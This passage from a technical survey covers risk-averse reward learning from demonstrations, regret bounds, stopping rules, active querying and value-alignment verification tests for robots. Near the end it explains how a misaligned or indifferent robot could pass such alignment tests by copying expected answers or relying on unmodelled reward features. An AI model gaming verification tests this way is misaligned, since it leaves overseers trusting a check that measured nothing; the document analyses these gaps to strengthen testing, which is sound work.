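The arm behaved as the theory predicts. The demonstrations contained no information about the uncertain region, so the sampled reward weights for that region ranged from −1 to 1. Their mean happened to be positive, and policies trained on the mean reward often entered the region. PG-BROIL avoided it and spent about as much time on the target as those policies did.

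In TrashBot, caution also improved ordinary performance. The white floor inside the border appeared in the preferred demonstrations, so the mean reward for standing on it was about as high as for collecting rubbish. But many sampled rewards gave the floor a negative weight. A policy that only stood on it would do badly under those rewards, so PG-BROIL had to collect rubbish to raise its CVaR. In the Atari game Boxing, PG-BROIL scored 23.9 on average, while no other method scored above 1.7.

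These gains are probably somewhat exaggerated. For TrashBot and Boxing, Javed and colleagues report results for the λ that worked best (0.8 and 0.3), but a user without the true reward could not choose λ by comparing true performance. The arm and Boxing results come from only three training runs per method. In a separate TrashBot comparison in the appendix, PG-BROIL collected 9.2 pieces but spent 2.04 steps in the border, more steps there than either method that optimised a single reward.

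Training without the linear program is also not guaranteed to find the best policy. In the grey-area test, training with λ = 0 gave a lower average return and a lower CVaR than training with λ = 0.2, although an exact solver would have achieved the highest CVaR at λ = 0. Javed and colleagues suspect that training becomes unstable because rewards enter and leave the tail abruptly. They tried entropic risk, which changes smoothly and has the same form as the cautious reward formula for language models, but the results were similar. The estimates of vᵢ are also noisy, whereas the linear program computes vᵢ exactly.

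### When the posterior has a formula

If the reward weights have a joint normal distribution, a policy's CVaR can be computed without posterior samples. The policy's return under the posterior is also normal, so at α = 0.95 its CVaR is the mean minus 2.06 standard deviations. For a task whose states can be listed, BROIL becomes the same kind of second-order cone program as the percentile criterion, with the standard deviation multiplied by 2.06(1 − λ).

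QVIRL, a 2026 variational method from Bajgar and colleagues, produces a posterior of roughly this form, and its tests include risk-sensitive policies. QVIRL could extend BROIL to tasks too large for MCMC. But, as with the percentile criterion, a normal distribution can misestimate the tail. It would give the shortcut a CVaR of −19.1 instead of −28.4.

### Optimising on the samples that set the bound

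With a sampled posterior, a policy can do well on the sampled rewards without doing well on the rest of the posterior. Brown and colleagues identify their linear program as a sample average approximation, a standard technique that replaces an expectation with an average over samples. Its optimum is too optimistic on average:

E[ best objective on the samples ] ≥ best true objective ≥ true objective of the chosen policy

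For any fixed policy and σ, the sample average is unbiased. But the optimiser picks the policy and σ that do best on these particular samples, so it tends to pick a pair that looks better on them than it really is.

The error shrinks with more samples, but it depends on how many fall in the tail. Brown and colleagues used 2,000 samples, which left 100 in the tail at α = 0.95 and 20 at α = 0.99. In TrashBot, Javed and colleagues kept only 20 samples, so the tail at α = 0.95 contained a single reward.

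In the tile task with TrashBot's α = 0.95 and λ = 0.8, BROIL picks the detour when it uses the full posterior. But with TrashBot's 20 samples, drawn independently, there is a 54% chance that none has a red-tile cost of 20. In nearly all of those cases, BROIL picks the shortcut, usually with a reported CVaR of −8 instead of −28.4. A robot trained to be cautious would therefore take the dangerous route about half the time.

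The value-at-risk bound has the same problem. Its confidence level holds only if the policy was fixed before the rewards were sampled. Suppose ten policies each cause serious harm under a different 6% of the posterior. With 59 samples, the chance that a given policy causes no harm under any sampled reward is 2.6%, within the 5% allowed by δ. But the chance that at least one of the ten looks harmless is about 24%, and an optimiser would choose that one. Hill climbing makes many more comparisons, trying 243 changes at each step in a grid of 81 cells with four actions.

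The remedy is to finish training, freeze the policy, and compute the bound with new reward samples from a separate run of the sampler. The ranking argument for the true reward then applies again. If the policy fails and is trained further, the next test also needs new samples. A designer who wants to test J finished policies on one set of samples and pick the best can do so by replacing δ with δ/J in each test.

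Fresh samples correct the optimism, but the bound must also cover enough of the tail to include the harmful reward. If the robot has wrongly settled on the shortcut, even the exact value-at-risk at 0.95 leaves that reward out, so the designer needs a higher level, such as 0.99.

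## How does a learner know it has seen enough, and what should it ask next?

If a policy fails its final test, more training may not help, because the demonstrations may lack the information needed to improve it. In the tile-crossing task, a robot that has never seen its demonstrator choose between a short red route and a long white one cannot work out how bad red tiles are without asking. Demonstrations take people's time, so the robot needs to know when it can stop asking and which question would help most.

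### Stopping when the bound is low enough

Trinh and colleagues call a set of demonstrations D sufficient if

P(regret(π, R) ≤ ε | D) ≥ α

The robot can stop asking for demonstrations when the value-at-risk of its policy's regret at level α is no higher than ε. After each demonstration, it samples rewards from the updated posterior, finds the best policy for the MAP reward, and bounds the value-at-risk of that policy's normalised regret. It asks for another demonstration if the bound is above ε. If a baseline policy exists, the robot can instead stop when it is confident that the new policy improves on the baseline by a chosen percentage.

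Trinh and colleagues compared their rule with two they adapted from supervised learning. The convergence rule stops when the MAP policy has stayed the same for p demonstrations in a row. The validation rule sets aside every i-th demonstration and stops when the policy agrees with all the held-out ones. Neither rule measures how much the policy could lose. Suppose the robot in the tile task sees a demonstration that involves only white tiles. It learns nothing about red tiles, so its MAP policy is still the shortcut. With p = 1, the convergence rule would stop there, although the shortcut's value-at-risk at 0.99 is 36.

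The simulated tests covered four domains: a grid with four kinds of cell, a road with traffic, a spacecraft landing on the moon (Lunar Lander), and a robot that must reach a goal smoothly while avoiding a lava pit (Lavaworld). Each demonstration was the best action in one random state on the grid and the road, and a whole optimal trajectory in Lunar Lander and Lavaworld. The regret thresholds ranged from 0.1 to 0.5 of the random policy's regret, with α = 0.95.

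The tests scored each rule by

F1 = TP / (TP + ½(FP + FN))

where TP counts the times the robot stopped with a true regret within the threshold, FP the times it stopped too early, and FN the times it kept asking although its policy was already good enough.

In the gridworld and driving tasks, the value-at-risk rule had an F1 score near 1 at every threshold and needed at least 25% fewer demonstrations than the validation rule. The convergence rule needed fewer still, with a median difference of 12%, but its F1 score was much lower. In Lunar Lander and Lavaworld, the value-at-risk rule needed the fewest demonstrations. Across all domains, its F1 scores were significantly higher than the convergence rule's but not significantly higher than the validation rule's, so its advantage over the validation rule is that it needs fewer demonstrations.

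The rule based on improvement over a baseline did about as well. For required improvements of 20%, 40% and 60%, its F1 scores were 1.00, 0.97 and 0.95 on the grid and the road, and 0.99 throughout in the other two domains. Trinh and colleagues attribute the decline to robots that kept asking after they could have stopped. The type of error matters for safety, but F1 penalizes stopping too early and stopping too late equally. A robot that stopped correctly 90 times and too early 10 times would also score 0.95.

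The robots still needed a lot of data. In the grid and road tasks, they had to see the right action in about two-thirds of all states before stopping, so they had to generalise to only the remaining third.

### Eleven people

People who could choose what to demonstrate did better. Trinh and colleagues asked 11 participants to teach a simulated robot on the grid and the road, once with each stopping rule, without telling them which rule was in use. Participants received the reward weights for the grid but chose their own for the road. The regret threshold was 0.3. Afterwards, participants rated from 1 to 5 how well the robot's policy matched what they wanted.

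| | Value-at-risk | Convergence | Validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid: states demonstrated | 22% | 45% | 64% |
| Grid: average rating | 4.31 | 3.47 | 4.00 |
| Road: states demonstrated | 25% | 69% | 60% |
| Road: average rating | 4.15 | 3.00 | 4.00 |

The savings in demonstrations were statistically significant, but the differences in ratings were not. With 11 participants, the study could easily have missed a real difference in ratings. The ratings also measure how good a policy looked to the person who taught it, not its regret. People can easily overlook a rare but serious mistake when they view a policy.

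At the same threshold, the value-at-risk rule needed over 60% fewer demonstrations from people than in the simulations. Trinh and colleagues suggest this is because people picked informative states instead of random ones. Participants still chose suboptimal actions 14% of the time on the grid and 8% on the road.

### Asking where the bound is worst

The robot can also choose for itself which states to ask about. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown, Cui and Niekum, 2018) introduced ActiveVaR, which computes the value-at-risk of regret separately for each state the robot could start from. The robot asks what to do in the state with the highest value-at-risk, updates the posterior, and repeats until every state's value-at-risk is below ε.

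ActiveVaR differs from Active Sampling, an earlier method that asks wherever the demonstrator's action is hardest to predict. In one example grid, every path from the right-hand edge crosses a blue cell. Active Sampling asks about states on that edge twice, while ActiveVaR asks once and then moves on to a state beside a yellow cell. The robot cannot avoid the blue cells, so it loses nothing by not knowing how bad they are. Methods that choose questions by minimax regret also save effort by ignoring rewards that cannot affect the choice of policy.

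Brown and colleagues tested ActiveVaR on 8-by-8 grids with 48 features, where it reduced regret faster than Active Sampling or random questions. They also tested a version in which the robot shows a short trajectory and the person marks the good and bad parts. In that version, a method called ARC, which searches for the most informative trajectory, learned more from each question but took 866 seconds to choose one, compared with 0.01 seconds for ActiveVaR.

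In that test, ActiveVaR was only slightly better than random questions, probably because almost any state in those grids is informative. Its advantage was larger in a grid with barriers and sparse rewards, where few states are informative. There, random questions took about 3.45 times as many demonstrations as ActiveVaR to bring the worst-case loss below 0.01.

A table-setting task shows how the method could work outside a grid. The robot learns where a person wants a vase or a spoon. It generates 50 random arrangements of the table, finds the one where its placement has the highest value-at-risk, and asks the person to place the object in that arrangement. Over 100 trials with simulated preferences, choosing questions this way led to smaller errors than asking random ones, and the bound stayed above the actual worst error. Regret here is the distance between the robot's placement and the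 person's, so anyone can judge whether a threshold such as two centimetres is strict enough.

For other tasks, Brown and colleagues suggest dividing regret by the optimal return to get a percentage. Like percentage improvement, this fails when returns are negative. If a red tile costs 20, dividing the shortcut's regret of 36 by the detour's return of −6 gives −600%, which is below any positive threshold, so the robot would stop asking. Dividing by the random policy's regret, as Trinh and colleagues do, avoids the problem.

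Trinh and colleagues combined ActiveVaR's questions with their own stopping rules on the grid and the road. The robot then needed about 13% fewer states than with random demonstrations, with no loss of accuracy. This reduction is modest compared with the 60% difference between human teachers and random demonstrations, although the two figures come from different experiments.

ActiveVaR has two weaknesses. One is that a state's regret includes the robot's later mistakes. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives an example with two junctions. At the first, one exit earns 2 points and the other loses 2. Both lead to the second, where one exit earns 10 and the other loses 10. The robot doesn't know which exits are good, so suppose it tosses a coin at each junction. With γ = 0.9, its regret is 2 + 0.9 × 10 = 11 from the first junction and 10 from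 the second, so ActiveVaR queries the first. If the robot is equally likely to start at either junction, the answer reduces its average regret from 10.5 to 9.5. Querying the second would have reduced it to 1. ActiveVaR would query the second junction next, so in this example the mistake delays the more useful query by only one step.

The other weakness is that the stopping rule checks each starting state separately, and a low value-at-risk from every state doesn't guarantee a low value-at-risk for the policy as a whole. Suppose there are ten equally likely starting states, and the robot loses 100 points from each of them under a different 4% of the posterior. At α = 0.95, the value-at-risk from every state is 0, so the robot stops. But under 40% of the posterior, the robot loses 100 points from one of the ten states, which makes its average regret 10, so the policy's value-at-risk is 10.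 Checking each state at 0.995 instead of 0.95 would fix this, because each state's regret could then exceed its bound under at most 0.5% of the posterior, or at most 5% across all ten states.

### Asking for information about regret

*PAC Apprenticeship Learning* replaces ActiveVaR's rule with PAC-EIG. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", and here means that regret is below ε with posterior probability of at least α (1 − δ in the paper's notation). EIG stands for expected information gain, which is how much an answer is expected to reduce the learner's uncertainty.

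A learner that chooses questions only to reduce its uncertainty about its policy's regret can miss useful ones. Suppose the learner can take a safe action worth 0, or choose between two others, one worth +50 and the other −100, without knowing which is which. It takes the safe action, so its regret is certainly 50. No answer could reduce its uncertainty about its regret, so it would never ask which action is worth +50.

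PAC-EIG therefore compares the robot's action with each alternative separately. The immediate regret relative to an action a in state s is

max( 0, Q(s, a) − Q(s, π(s)) )

where Q is the optimal action value. This is what the robot loses by taking its own action once instead of a, if it acts optimally afterwards. PAC-EIG sorts this number into three classes:

- correct, if it is zero
- approximately correct, if it is above zero but below ε(1 − γ)
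- not correct, if it is ε(1 − γ) or more

The factor 1 − γ turns a limit on total regret into a limit per step. If the robot loses less than ε(1 − γ) at every step, its discounted total loss is below ε(1 − γ) × (1 + γ + γ² + …) = ε.

The robot then asks about the state where it expects the expert's answer to tell it most about these classes. To estimate this, it draws sets of action values from the posterior, works out the classes for each, and simulates the expert's answer. An answer is informative if it is much more probable given the classes than on average over the posterior. Suppose two actions are equally likely to be the better one. Finding out for certain which is better would give ln 2, or 0.69, nats of information (the unit for natural logarithms). An expert who picks the better action 73% of the time provides 0.11 nats per answer, and one who picks it 99% of the time provides about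 0.64.

If several actions are equally good, the expert's choice among them contains no information, however unpredictable it is. A rival method that asks about the states where the expert's action is most unpredictable therefore fails. One test grid had a "jail" cell that the robot could never leave. Every action there had the same effect, so the expert picked at random, and the rival method asked about the jail forever and learned nothing useful. PAC-EIG learned an optimal policy within 10 questions for all 16 random seeds.

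The other two tests used grids with a random reward in every cell, again with 16 seeds each. On an 8-by-8 grid where the robot could start anywhere, ActiveVaR did about as well as PAC-EIG, and both beat the remaining methods. On a 10-by-10 grid with only two starting cells, the best method was a version of PAC-EIG that weights each state by how often the policy visits it. By question 50, this version had reached zero true regret and met the criterion for ε = 0.1 and α = 0.9. Plain PAC-EIG did no better than ActiveVaR there, so the improvement came from the weighting rather than from information gain. ActiveVaR might benefit from similar weights.

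The methods chose each question in under 0.03 seconds, but sampling the posterior on the 10-by-10 grid took about five minutes after every answer. A person answering 50 questions would spend about four hours waiting.

### A guarantee of a trillion questions

PAC-EIG has an upper bound on the expected number of questions it asks, the first such bound for active learning from an imperfect expert. The proof has three steps, where S is the number of states and A is the number of actions.

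1. If the policy fails the criterion, its regret is at least ε under more than 1 − α of the posterior. Under each of those rewards, the robot must lose at least ε(1 − γ) in a single step somewhere. With S states, at least one state must therefore have a probability of at least (1 − α)/S of such a mistake.
2. In that state, the robot's action also has a reasonable chance of being right. PAC-EIG always chooses the action most likely to be optimal, and with A actions that probability is at least 1/A. The expert behaves differently depending on whether the robot's action is right or clearly wrong, so the expert's answer must provide some minimum amount of information.
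3. The learner starts with a finite amount of uncertainty, at most S × A × (A − 1) × ln 3 nats. Dividing this by the minimum information per question gives the largest expected number of questions.

The minimum information per question is

(1 − α) × (1 − exp(−β(1 − γ)ε))² / ( 4A²(A − 1)³S )

and the limit is therefore

4 ln 3 × A³(A − 1)⁴S² / ( (1 − α) × (1 − exp(−β(1 − γ)ε))² )

With 100 states, 4 actions, β = 4, ε = 0.1, α = 0.9 and a discount factor of 0.9, the initial uncertainty is at most 1,318 nats and each question is guaranteed to provide only 8.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ nats, so the limit is about 1.5 trillion questions. The robots in the experiment could also stay where they were, and that fifth action raises the limit to about 9 trillion, but the experiment needed only 50 questions.

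The minimum is so small because the proof assumes the worst at every step. The dangerous mistake has a probability of only 0.001, divided among three alternative actions. The better action is only slightly better, so the expert prefers it by just 4%, much less than in most states worth asking about. The proof also allows for removing all the initial uncertainty, which the robot doesn't need to do. One answer with five possible actions provides at most ln 5, or 1.6 nats, so the 50 answers in the experiment provided at most 80 nats. With a perfect expert, one query in each of the 100 states would be enough, but the formula still gives 2.3 billion queries.

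This number is useless for deciding how much of an expert's time to book, and the paper doesn't claim that the limit is tight. The theorem is still useful because it rules out getting stuck. As long as the policy fails the criterion, there is an informative question left, and PAC-EIG will ask one. The method that kept asking about the jail has no such guarantee. The limit also grows only polynomially with the number of states and actions, even though the number of possible policies grows exponentially.

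The trillion questions also don't loosen the bound on regret. The robot checks the criterion against its posterior after each answer and can stop as soon as the policy passes. The theorem guarantees only that the policy will pass eventually, assuming an exact posterior and a known β. It applies to plain PAC-EIG, not the weighted version that needed 50 questions.

### Does repeated checking weaken the bound?

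If a robot checks its bound after every demonstration and stops the first time the policy passes, the policy has many chances to pass by luck. This matters for some parts of the guarantee but not others.

Repeated checking affects the confidence level 1 − δ, which covers errors from using a finite sample of rewards. Trinh and colleagues' algorithm uses the same δ at every check. With δ = 0.05 and 20 checks on independent samples, the chance that at least one bound falls below the true value-at-risk can be as high as 64%.

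The correction is to divide the allowed risk among the checks. *Stopping Bayesian Optimization with Probabilistic Regret Bounds* (Wilson, 2024) addresses a similar problem in Bayesian optimisation, which uses a probabilistic model of an expensive function to search for its best input. Wilson's rule stops the search when the best input found so far is probably within ε of the optimum. He splits the allowed risk between the model's own uncertainty and sampling error, then spreads the sampling part over all the checks so that the total is never exceeded. For 20 checks, we could use δ = 0.0025 at each check instead of 0.05. At α = 0.95, this only about doubles the minimum number of independent reward samples, from 59 to 117.

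By contrast, if the model and the prior are right, stopping early doesn't weaken α, the share of the posterior, because at least α of the posterior has regret within the threshold whichever demonstrations make the robot stop. *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (2018) proves a similar result for the posterior odds between two hypotheses, for any stopping rule. The argument also holds when the learner chooses its questions, provided each choice depends only on earlier answers.

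However, this guarantee is again an average over possible rewards, and a robot works for people with one particular reward. Suppose two rewards have the same prior probability, and an action is harmful under one and harmless under the other. The demonstrator avoids the action 73% of the time if it is harmful and half the time if it is harmless. When the action is harmful, a robot that checks once, after 20 demonstrations, has a 0.7% chance of being at least 95% sure that it is harmless. If the robot instead checks after every demonstration, its chance of reaching that point at some time during the 20 nearly triples, to 2.0%.

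This risk has an upper limit, however long the robot continues. To become 95% sure, the robot needs odds of 19 to 1. If the two hypotheses start out equally likely, the evidence must favour the wrong one by a factor of 19 to mislead it, and by Ville's inequality the probability that this ever happens is at most 1/19, or 5.3%. The limit changes with the prior. If the harmful reward starts with a probability of 0.1, the odds are already 9 to 1 in favour of harmlessness, so evidence that favours harmlessness by a factor of only 2.1 is enough to mislead the robot, and the limit rises to 47%. If the harmful reward starts at 0.05 or less, the robot is at least 95% sure of harmlessness before it has seen anything.

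De Heide and Grünwald (2017), in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*, show the same weakness in simulated experiments. The posterior odds were accurate when they drew the true effect from the prior and stopped as soon as the odds reached 10 to 1. When they instead fixed the effect at one plausible value, the odds were slightly wrong for a fixed sample size and much too high with early stopping. They argue that early stopping is safe only if the prior expresses the user's actual beliefs, not if it was chosen for convenience. The uniform prior over reward weights is a convenience, and it gives almost no probability to rewards dominated by one feature.

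Wilson's experiments support this. When the functions came from the model he assumed, his rule returned an acceptable answer in 96% to 100% of runs, against a target of 95%. When the software had to estimate the model's settings from the data, the figure fell to 88% in one test. On Hartmann-6, a standard test function, it was 64%, because in a third of the runs the fitted model was smoother than the function and the search settled on a local optimum. *Regret-Based (ε, δ)-optimal Stopping Criteria for Bayesian Optimization* (Wang, Wang and Wei, 2026) derives a stopping rule from tighter regret bounds for one widely used search algorithm, also with a guarantee that holds when the search ends.

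Wilson recommends more cautious priors. For a robot, that means giving harmful rewards enough prior probability that only substantial evidence can rule them out. The designer can then pick one such reward, simulate a demonstrator who has it, and count how often the robot stops asking questions while its policy is still dangerous.

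## Can an agent's alignment be checked with a few test questions?

Computing a performance bound requires the demonstrations or preferences behind the reward posterior. A hospital that buys a finished robot may have neither, but it can still question the robot. In *Value Alignment Verification* (2021), Brown, Schneider, Dragan and Niekum propose a "driver's test", a short list of questions that a person can ask any agent to check whether it acts on that person's values.

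### What counts as passing?

Suppose the tester can write down their reward function R. An agent with policy π is ε-aligned if its regret is at most ε from every state s:

Vmax(s, R) − V(s, π, R) ≤ ε

This is stricter than limiting average regret, because one bad starting state is enough to break it. Exact alignment means ε = 0.

The tester looks for the shortest list of questions that keeps two error rates within chosen limits. The false pass rate is the probability that an agent that isn't ε-aligned passes, and the false failure rate is the probability that an ε-aligned agent fails. Both limits are needed because a test that fails every agent has a false pass rate of zero.

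An agent can be aligned without having the tester's exact reward. In the tile-crossing task, suppose the tester thinks a red tile is 3 times as bad as a white one. A robot whose reward penalizes red tiles 10 times as much as white ones still takes the detour, so it is exactly aligned on that floor. A robot whose reward penalizes them only 1.5 times as much takes the shortcut, which has a regret of 2, so it is ε-aligned only if ε is at least 2.

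### From a reward function to a list of inequalities

The exact test assumes that the robot is rational, meaning that it acts optimally for some reward R′ of its own, and that R′ is a weighted sum of the same features the tester uses. The tester has to find out whether the robot's weights w′ lead to good behaviour.

Exact alignment requires every policy that is optimal under R′ to be optimal under R as well. Checking only that the tester's own policy is optimal under R′ is not enough, because a robot whose reward is zero everywhere would also pass. Every policy is optimal under a zero reward, so that robot could just as well follow one that drops patients.

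Brown and Niekum (2018), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the weaker condition to choose demonstrations for a learner. This does little harm there because they assume the learner never settles on a constant reward when another reward fits the demonstrations, but a tester can't assume this about someone else's robot.

To derive the test, suppose the tester has a single best action a in each state s. Let μ(s, a) be the expected discounted feature totals from taking a in s and then following the tester's optimal policy. For every state s and every other action b, the test requires

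w′ · (μ(s, a) − μ(s, b)) > 0

If all these inequalities hold, changing the tester's policy in any state makes it strictly worse under the robot's reward. A policy that no such change can improve is optimal, and because every change makes this one worse, it is the robot's only optimal policy, so the robot is exactly aligned. Conversely, a robot with any other optimal policy violates at least one inequality. The all-zero reward fails because 0 is not greater than 0.

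Each inequality cuts the space of possible weights in half and keeps one side, called a half-space. The weights that satisfy every inequality lie where all the half-spaces overlap.

When the tester's preferences include ties, the region can leave out some aligned robots. For example, the tester might like two ways of lifting a patient equally and a third less. A robot that ranks the first lift highest, then the third, then the second will always use the first, so it is aligned. But it fails the comparison between the second and third lifts.

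Ties can also cause false passes if the tester computes the feature totals for only one optimal policy. Suppose one corridor leads to a prize worth 2, and another leads to a room with a choice of two prizes that the tester values at 1 each. The robot agrees except that it values the second prize in the room at 10. If the tester's policy happens to take the first prize in the room, the test compares 2 with 1 and the robot passes, although it would actually go to the room for the second prize. The tester can avoid this by repeating the comparison for every deterministic policy that is optimal under R, but there may be a great many.

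### Removing the questions that add nothing

A grid of 81 cells with four actions produces 243 inequalities, three for each cell. Most follow from the others. In a version of the tile task where the robot can also wander about, let c be the robot's cost for a white tile and d its cost for a red one. Three of the inequalities might be

c > 0, d > 2c and d > c

The first condition is that the robot doesn't pace up and down on white tiles, and the second is that it prefers the detour. The third follows from adding these two, so the tester can drop it.

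A linear program finds these redundancies. For each inequality, it searches for weights that satisfy all the others but violate this one. If none exist, the inequality is redundant and is dropped. The remaining inequalities make up the test.

Brown and Niekum's teaching experiments suggest that roughly 17 to 51 half-spaces might remain. On 20 random 9-by-9 grids with eight features, their algorithm needed about 17 demonstrated actions on average to cover every remaining half-space, and one action can cover up to three.

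### How many questions?

The number of questions needed depends on what the robot can report. In the table, k is the number of features and m is the maximum number of possible next states for each action. The last column is for Brown and Niekum's slippery gridworlds, where k is 8 and m is 3.

| What the robot reports | Questions needed | In the gridworlds |
|---|---|---|
| All its reward weights | 1 | 1 |
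| Its reward in a chosen state | At most k | 8 |
| The value of a chosen state or action | At most k(m + 1) | 32 |
| Which of two trajectories it prefers | One per remaining half-space | Roughly 17 to 51 |

Each reported reward gives one linear equation in the weights, so k states with independent features determine all the weights. The tester can also compute a reward from the robot's values with the subtraction that ValueWalk uses, which takes one question about an action and up to m about the next states. In all these cases, the tester then knows the weights and can check the inequalities without further questions.

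A preference provides only one inequality. If the robot prefers trajectory A to trajectory B, then w′ · (Φ(A) − Φ(B)) > 0, where Φ gives a trajectory's feature totals. The tester therefore needs pairs of trajectories whose feature differences define the remaining half-spaces.

In Brown, Schneider and colleagues' island gridworld, two preference questions are enough to check a robot's alignment. The robot has to cross white cells to reach a green goal, and blue cells are water. One question tests whether the robot prefers reaching the goal to spending longer on white cells, and the other tests whether it prefers white cells to water.

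Suppose the robot's rewards for green, white and blue cells are g, w and b, and the task ends at the goal. An extra step on a white cell delays the goal, so the robot avoids it if w + γg < g, or w < (1 − γ)g. The robot prefers white cells to water if b < w. If both conditions hold, replacing the water cells on any route from the start to the goal with white ones raises the return, and removing unnecessary steps raises it again. If water never offers a shorter way, the result is a shortest dry route, which is what the tester wants. If water did offer a shortcut, the tester would also need to ask how many white cells are worth crossing to avoid a blue one.

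### Robots that only show their actions

Many robots run a neural network that maps camera images to movements. These robots have no reward function to query, so a tester can only put them in a state and see what they do. Brown, Schneider and colleagues consider three ways of choosing the states.

One way uses critical states, where the choice of action matters a lot. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, define a state as critical if

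max Q(s, a) − average Q(s, a) > t

where both the maximum and the average are over the available actions, and t is a threshold. They wanted to help people decide when to trust a robot, so they computed these states from the robot's own values and showed people what it did there.

In the first study, 72 people judged a policy for the video game Pong. Seeing a wrong action in a critical state significantly reduced people's trust. Leaving an important state out of the set did not, although the omission suggested that the policy hadn't learned that the state mattered.

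In a second study, 60 people compared two driving policies, one that crashed about once every 700 steps and one that crashed about once every 640. People who saw ten critical states for each policy chose to take control from the worse policy significantly more often than from the better one. People who saw a minute of driving or randomly chosen states made no such distinction. Stated trust in the two policies did not differ significantly.

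The alignment test reverses Huang and colleagues' procedure. The tester computes the critical states from their own reward and checks the robot's action in each, so a state stays in the test even if the robot fails to recognise that it is important.

The threshold can still leave out states with serious dangers. If 99 actions in a state are equally good and one loses 100 points, the average value is only 1 below the best, so a threshold of 5 would leave the state out. A policy can also lose a little in many states that aren't critical. Losing 0.5 at every step adds up to a regret of 5 at a discount factor of 0.9.

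The tester can also choose states using machine teaching. Brown and Niekum's algorithm, Set Cover Optimal Teaching, finds a small set of demonstrations that would teach the tester's policy to a learner. It lists the half-spaces that each possible demonstration covers, then repeatedly picks the demonstration that covers the most new ones. The tester then asks the robot what it would do in the states along those demonstrations.

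Each half-space comes from comparing a good action with a worse one in a particular state. The most direct heuristic is to put the robot in that state and check that it chooses a good action.

None of these tests can prove alignment. If the robot's policy can be arbitrary, correct answers in 17 cells of an 81-cell grid give no information about the other 64. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) represents alignment as a hidden hypothesis that determines how an agent behaves after every possible history of interaction, but a finite test can sample only some of those histories.

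Assuming that the robot is rational helps, but a misaligned robot could still pass. A rational robot that chooses a over b values a at least as much as b, but may not value it more. If a robot's reward is zero everywhere, any action is rational for it, so it could pass every action question by copying the tester's recordings where it has them, and act arbitrarily elsewhere. A preference question would detect this only if the robot can answer that it has no preference.

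### Testing drivers

Few people could write down reward weights for good driving, and a continuous road has too many states to list. Brown, Schneider and colleagues therefore also built tests from preferences between pairs of trajectories, with the tester's answers as the answer key. Each answer defines a half-space of reward weights. The tester can again remove the redundant ones, or use a posterior sampled from the preferences to discard answers that are probably mistakes.

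In a simulated driving task, six questions drawn from 100 synthetic preferences made a perfect test. An agent that answers at random has only a 1 in 64 chance of passing a six-question test. Agents with a consistent but wrong reward are harder to catch, because that reward still leads them to the right answer on many questions.

In a pilot with preferences from real people, accuracy was only 72%. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of the agents were misaligned and what kinds of errors the test made. If 72% of the agents were misaligned, a test that failed every agent would be just as accurate. A safety test also needs a low false pass rate, which overall accuracy doesn't measure.

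Short tests are especially sensitive to mistakes in the answer key. If the person writing the key gets 10% of questions wrong, six independent answers are all correct only 53% of the time. A single mistake can fail every agent that agrees with the person's real preferences. Removing redundant questions makes this worse, because those questions could have exposed the mistake. Asking a few extra questions and tolerating an occasional mismatch would reduce false failures but would also let more misaligned agents pass.

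### Two questions for every environment

Passing the exact test in one environment doesn't guarantee alignment in another. Suppose a red tile carries a penalty of 3 in the tester's reward function and 5 in the robot's. On the original floor, the detour is better under both. If the hospital replaces one red tile on the shortcut with carpet that carries no penalty, the tester's total penalty is 5 for the shortcut and 6 for the detour, so the tester now prefers the shortcut. The robot's total for the shortcut is 7, so it still takes the detour.

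Brown, Schneider and colleagues prove that two queries can verify ε-alignment for a rational agent in every environment with the same states and rewards, even if the actions, transition probabilities, discount factor and starting states differ. The proof assumes that the tester can freely design the test environments and that each query reveals the agent's choice in every state.

A simple construction shows why two tests are enough. The tester rescales their reward so that the best state is worth 1 and the worst 0. In every other state s, the robot can either stay there forever or take a gamble that sends it permanently to the best state with probability p and to the worst with probability 1 − p. The tester would stay if the state's rescaled reward, R(s), is greater than p and gamble if it is less than p.

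For each state s, set p to R(s) − η in the first environment and R(s) + η in the second, where η is a small margin. If a robot strictly prefers to stay in the first environment and to gamble in the second, it must value every state within η of the tester's value, once we rescale its reward in the same way. (A robot that valued the worst state at least as much as the best couldn't strictly prefer both answers.) The robot's regret in any environment with those states is then at most 2η/(1 − γ). For a regret bound of 0.1 with γ = 0.9, η has to be 0.005.

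Learning the reward from scratch takes more queries than checking it. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives an algorithm that learns the reward in on the order of log(d/ε) experiments, where d is the number of states and ε is the accuracy, if the experimenter can design any environment. The algorithm in effect runs a binary search over p in every state at once. A tester who already knows the correct value of p for each state only has to check just above and just below it.

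The test is harder to run than it sounds, even though it has only two queries. With 81 states, those queries require 158 choices, and the tester must know their own reward in each state to within about 0.005. The tester must also be able to offer gambles such as a 3% chance that the robot ends up forever in a state where it has dropped a patient. This might be possible in a simulator, if the robot makes the same choices there as on the ward.

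A robot that is indifferent to everything could pass the test by choosing the right actions. Amin and Singh point out that people who want to learn an agent's reward are usually interested in agents they believe to be non-trivial, meaning not indifferent in this way, but a safety test also has to check that belief.

### What if the robot isn't what the test assumes?

The shared-feature assumption can fail without affecting the test answers. Suppose a robot's reward function penalizes a red tile no more than a white one but adds 5 points for going past a charging point on the detour. The detour's return is then −1 and the shortcut's is −4, so the robot prefers the detour and passes the test. After the hospital moves the charging point, the robot takes the shortcut across the red tiles. The two-environment test is less vulnerable to this problem because it checks the reward in each state instead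 of a few weights, but the tester's description of each state still has to include everything that affects the robot's reward.

In *Verification and Validation of AI Systems Using Explanations*, Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein address a related problem by checking the robot's reasons for its actions. In their example, a self-driving car has only seen dogs cross the road with people. It correctly stops for a person with dogs, but an explanation of its reward shows a weight of 0.5 for the combination and only 0.15 for dogs, so the car might not stop for a dog alone.

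REVEALE takes the MAP reward from a Bayesian REX posterior and shows a critic how much each feature contributes to the reward in the test states. If the critic rejects an explanation, they can supply the correct one or compare the rejected one with an explanation from another sampled reward. REVEALE then discards every reward that conflicts with the critic's feedback. For a linear reward, the gradient with respect to the features is the list of weights, so one correct explanation from the critic gives all the weights. If the critic can only compare pairs, seven comparisons of randomly generated explanations are enough to remove 99% of the ambiguity in the paper's analysis.

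In five small test domains, REVEALE predicted rankings in new situations more accurately than the standard methods and generally produced safer behaviour. But it needs access to the learned reward and needs a critic who can recognise a good explanation. It too assumes that the features can express the intended reward. Mahmud and colleagues leave formal guarantees under different assumptions about the critic's accuracy to future work.

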